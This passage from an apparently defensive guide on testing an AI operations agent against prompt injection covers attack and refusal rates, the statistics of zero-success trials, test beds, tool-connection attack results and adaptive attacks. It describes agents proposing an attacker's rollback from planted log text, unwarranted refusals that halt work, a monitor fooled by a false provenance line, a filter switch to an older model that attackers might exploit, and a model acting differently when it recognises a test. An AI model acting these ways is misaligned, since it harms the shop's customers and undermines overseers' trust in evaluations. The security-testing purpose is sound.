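| Task success | Runs in which the agent finds the leak and proposes the right rollback | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
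| Attack success | Runs in which the agent proposes the attacker's version | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Unsafe tool calls | Calls that break the policy, out of all calls | 2 of 800 | 14 of 1,000 |
| Blocked attempts | Unsafe calls that the gate stops | 2 of 2 | 13 of 14 |
| Refusals that halt work | Runs in which the agent stops although it has enough evidence | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Time to first useful action | Median time until a query that separates the possible causes | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
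| Cost | Average price of the model per run | $4.40 | $8.00 |

The attack success rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. The agent also proposed the attacker's version once without any attack, so the planted text accounts for about 12.5 percentage points of that. With only 40 runs, the 15% is compatible with true rates from about 6% to 30%.

The gate blocked 13 of 14 unsafe calls (93%), but the one it missed matters more than the percentage because a single wrong rollback can expose every customer. The percentage can even rise when the agent gets worse, since a reckless agent makes many unsafe attempts that are easy to block. Bilal and colleagues therefore want studies to report attempted and executed violations separately, with raw counts, and not to let high task success make up for a violation.

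A query for the number of open database connections might count as the first useful action, but a third reading of the same error log would not. The team has to decide which queries count as useful before it sees the results.

The costs use the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026): $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A clean run that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs $4.00 + $0.40 = $4.40. An attacked run that reads 900,000 and writes 20,000 costs $7.20 + $0.80 = $8.00. An attack can therefore nearly double the bill without changing the diagnosis.

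An agent that can act also needs a test of its trial rollouts. In an invented example from Bilal and colleagues, 20 rollouts contain a harmful change and 20 are healthy. The system correctly reverses 18 of the harmful ones (90%) and wrongly reverses 2 of the healthy ones (10%). Reporting only that it reversed half of all rollouts would hide both rates.

### What zero successes can prove

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of LogJack's planted commands in 160 trials, but its true rate may be above zero. If each trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A standard 95% interval leaves out any rate that would make such a clean result less than 2.5% likely. Its upper end therefore solves

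(1 − p)^160 = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) ≈ 0.023

Shah reports the same upper limit, 2.3%. When a large number of trials produces no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3.7 divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 2.3% sounds safe until an attacker keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.023, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 21% for 10 attempts, 50% for 30 and 90% for 100. A web visitor could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. However, 2.3% is the highest rate that fits the test result, not the most likely one, so these figures are risks that the test doesn't rule out.

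Both formulas assume that trials are independent, but often they are not. LogJack's 160 trials consist of 32 texts with five trials each, and GPT-4o responded to some texts the same way every time. If repeating a text always gave the same result, Sonnet's 160 trials would count as only 32, and the upper limit would rise to 10.9%. Bilal and colleagues recommend treating repeated runs of one incident as a group when calculating uncertainty.

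Attempts by a real attacker may not be independent either. Suppose 2.3% of texts always work and the rest never do. Sending one text 100 times then has a 2.3% chance of succeeding, while sending 100 different texts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than that, but the chance is lower if the shop notices the attacker after ten attempts.

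To show that the true rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,700 independent trials without a successful attack, which would cost about $30,000 at $8.00 each. The team would also have to write thousands of different attacks. Making the harmful outcome impossible is usually cheaper. If the rollback tool can't install any version before 43, the success rate of planted text no longer matters for that harm.

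### Test beds for the ordinary part of the job

The shop's measurements need a realistic system with known faults. Researchers have built several:

| Test bed | Tasks | What the agent does | Use for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (2025) | 48 | Detects, explains and repairs faults in applications on Kubernetes | A ready-made application with telemetry, a shell and a way to inject faults |
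| ITBench (2025) | 94, of which 42 concern reliability | Diagnoses and repairs faults, with further tasks on security compliance and cloud costs | Tasks from several departments |
| *SREGym* (2026) | 90 | Diagnoses and repairs faults in a live system | Background noise and faults that spread across several machines |
| *SRE-Marathon* (2026) | A continuous stream | Looks after a live application while faults keep arriving | Repeatable fault sequences |
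| *Incident-Arena* (2026) | 20 | Diagnoses and repairs faults in live applications | Checks on the scope and durability of a repair |

*SRE-Marathon* suits paired tests particularly well because the same version and starting number always produce the same sequence of faults. The shop could run the sequence once without an attack and once with one. The agent gets no notice when a fault begins, so *SRE-Marathon* is a good test of an agent that watches a system continuously. To test an agent that starts from an alert, the shop would have to add its own alert.

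Without a durability check, a test that ends after five minutes would count a restart during the leak as a success. *Incident-Arena* reports in its comparison that AIOpsLab, *SREGym* and the reliability tasks in ITBench check neither the scope of a repair nor whether it lasts. Every case in *Incident-Arena* includes a fault, so the shop would have to add fault-free cases to test attacks on a healthy system.

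Bilal and colleagues cite early ITBench results in which agents completed 13.8% of the reliability tasks and 25.2% of the security compliance tasks. These scores are a poor guide to a new agent because they come from models of 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much stronger. The shop should measure its own agent's clean score, partly because a low score distorts the security results. An agent that fails before it reaches the logs will rarely follow instructions planted there, so it can look more secure than it is.

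The larger omission is the attacker. *Incident-Arena*'s comparison of test beds covers repair, scoring and scope, but has no category for hostile input. Bilal and colleagues warn that tests that use only clean, authoritative incident descriptions probably make autonomy look safer than it is. The test beds also tend to give agents general command-line access, while the shop's agent has three narrow tools. The shop could use AIOpsLab's or *SREGym*'s applications, but should replace the tools with its own and add the eight attacks from the table.

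*SREGym*'s scores depend on the record of the agent's steps or on a model that acts as judge. A judge that reads the agent's report may also read the planted text inside it, and could accept the false diagnosis for the same reason the agent did. Checking which version is running after the test avoids this problem.

### Attacks on two ways of connecting tools

How an agent connects to its tools also affects the results. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios on agents built with seven language models. They compared function calling, in which the agent's own program defines and runs the tools, with MCP, in which a separate server runs them. The attacks included prompt injection and older software attacks, such as malformed data, overloading and interception of messages between components.

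| Result | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 73.5% | 62.6% |
| Attacks on the surrounding software | Higher than with MCP | 57% |
| Attacks on the model | Lower than with MCP | 68.3% |

MCP's separate server made it harder to tamper with tools, but the protocol also passed more text to the model, which gave attackers more chances to mislead it. If the shop moved its tools from function calling to MCP, its overall attack success rate might fall while the false diagnosis and the rollback request became more dangerous. The shop would therefore have to test the model's inputs separately from the software around the model.

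The percentages have little bearing on a current operations agent. Gasmi and colleagues tested models available by mid-2025, used finance and healthcare tools, and deliberately kept the default settings, with no extra protection. Some attacks required the ability to intercept traffic or add tools, which a web visitor doesn't have. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the results, though it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300.

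Chained attacks, which pass through several parts of the system, succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. This is surprising because the paper's formula multiplies the steps' chances of success. To reach 91%, even a two-step chain needs each step to work about 95% of the time, far above the rate for all attacks. The chains must have contained unusually easy steps, or the judge may have counted partial successes. These results don't show that longer attacks are more likely to succeed.

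At the shop, extra steps should help the defender. Suppose the triage agent copies a customer's theory into its summary 80% of the time, the operations agent adopts it in 30% of those cases, and the gate passes 5% of the resulting proposals. The attack then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.2% of attempts. Measuring each step shows the team where an improvement would help most. Each rate after the first applies only to cases where the previous step succeeded, so the team can't multiply rates from unrelated tests.

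### Current models and attackers who adapt

Results for slightly older models in the same families give some idea of what to expect from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which reach it through outside content. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an operations agent. If each indirect attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 95%.

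Anthropic's models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the company's documentation that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario. A success rate per attempt doesn't show how many scenarios the attackers broke. Suppose a test has 50 scenarios with 200 attempts each, and 41 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The rate is 0.41% whether all 41 successes fall in one scenario or each falls in a different one, but the attacker broke 2% of the scenarios in the first case and 82% in the second. The shop should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack.

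Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model to date on an outside test of indirect injection. But when a safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic's products may pass it to the older Opus 4.8, and the company included this switch in its injection tests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in those tests ran on Opus 4.8. The robustness of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore overstate a customer's protection. Such a filter may block logs about break-ins because they resemble a request for help with hacking, and an attacker might plant text to trigger the switch.

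A later model isn't necessarily better in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests from its own users at the lowest rate of the models compared. The low refusal rate matters to the shop because an employee could ask the agent directly for something harmful. The shop needs a permission check rather than a filter to address that threat.

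PromptArmor, a company that assesses AI suppliers' risks, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on long business tasks also succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It bases the attacks on real-world attack chains and says its benchmark is the only one known to have defeated that model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such results, but they suggest that tests built around realistic work can find weaknesses that other tests miss.

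Laboratory results may also differ from behaviour at work because models can recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, the model's internal state indicated that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice. The audits covered general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema notes that the size and direction of the effect remain unclear. The finding is still a good reason to use ordinary service names and realistic traffic in the shop's tests.

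Attackers who know how a defence works can target it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a monitor that used provenance to decide which actions to flag. A single planted line with a false claim of origin got past it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged, because the monitor relied on a statement inside the tool's output. The agent's software closed this gap by matching each result to the tool call that produced it. The shop's author labels need the same protection, or a customer could write an engineer's name into a ticket and gain the engineer's credibility.

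The shop therefore needs adaptive attacks as well as a fixed set like LogJack's. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) studies 14 models, combining adaptive attacks with a method that isolates one variable at a time. The shop could give its testers the filter's templates and the gate's rules, then let them revise each attack up to 200 times. It should then add the attacks that worked to its fixed set, and keep some unpublished so nobody tunes the agent to them.

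### When to revise the model

A threat model describes a particular agent with particular inputs and powers. Four kinds of change should make the shop reopen it:

| Change | Example | What the shop should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can buy more database capacity | List the worst use of the tool, then test the gate with harmful values |
| New data source | The agent starts reading customer chats | Find out who can write there, add the boundary, then repeat the marker test |
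| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | Repeat every test that depends on the model's behaviour |
| New privilege | An engineer lends the agent permissions during an incident | Rank all eight threats again, since each may now do more damage |

Some changes happen without the shop deciding to make them. A supplier may update a tool, or a safety filter may switch to an older model. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on threat monitoring, also list refreshed search indexes, altered settings and gradual shifts in users' requests as causes of drift, a change in a system's behaviour after deployment. A new release of checkout can also cause drift, because it introduces new log messages.

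Some changes require repeating only some of the tests. A new AI model can't alter the permissions on the rollback tool, so the shop can keep results that depend only on that tool's code. But it has to repeat the tests of the false diagnosis and the rollback request, even if the new model scores better on public benchmarks. The shop should also revisit the threat model after a real attack or a near miss, starting with the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

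The shop can automate part of this by storing the versions of the model, tools, instructions and gate rules with each test result. A nightly program compares those versions with the live system and marks any result that no longer applies. If a marked result concerns a high-ranking threat, the program also withdraws the affected write tool until someone repeats the test.
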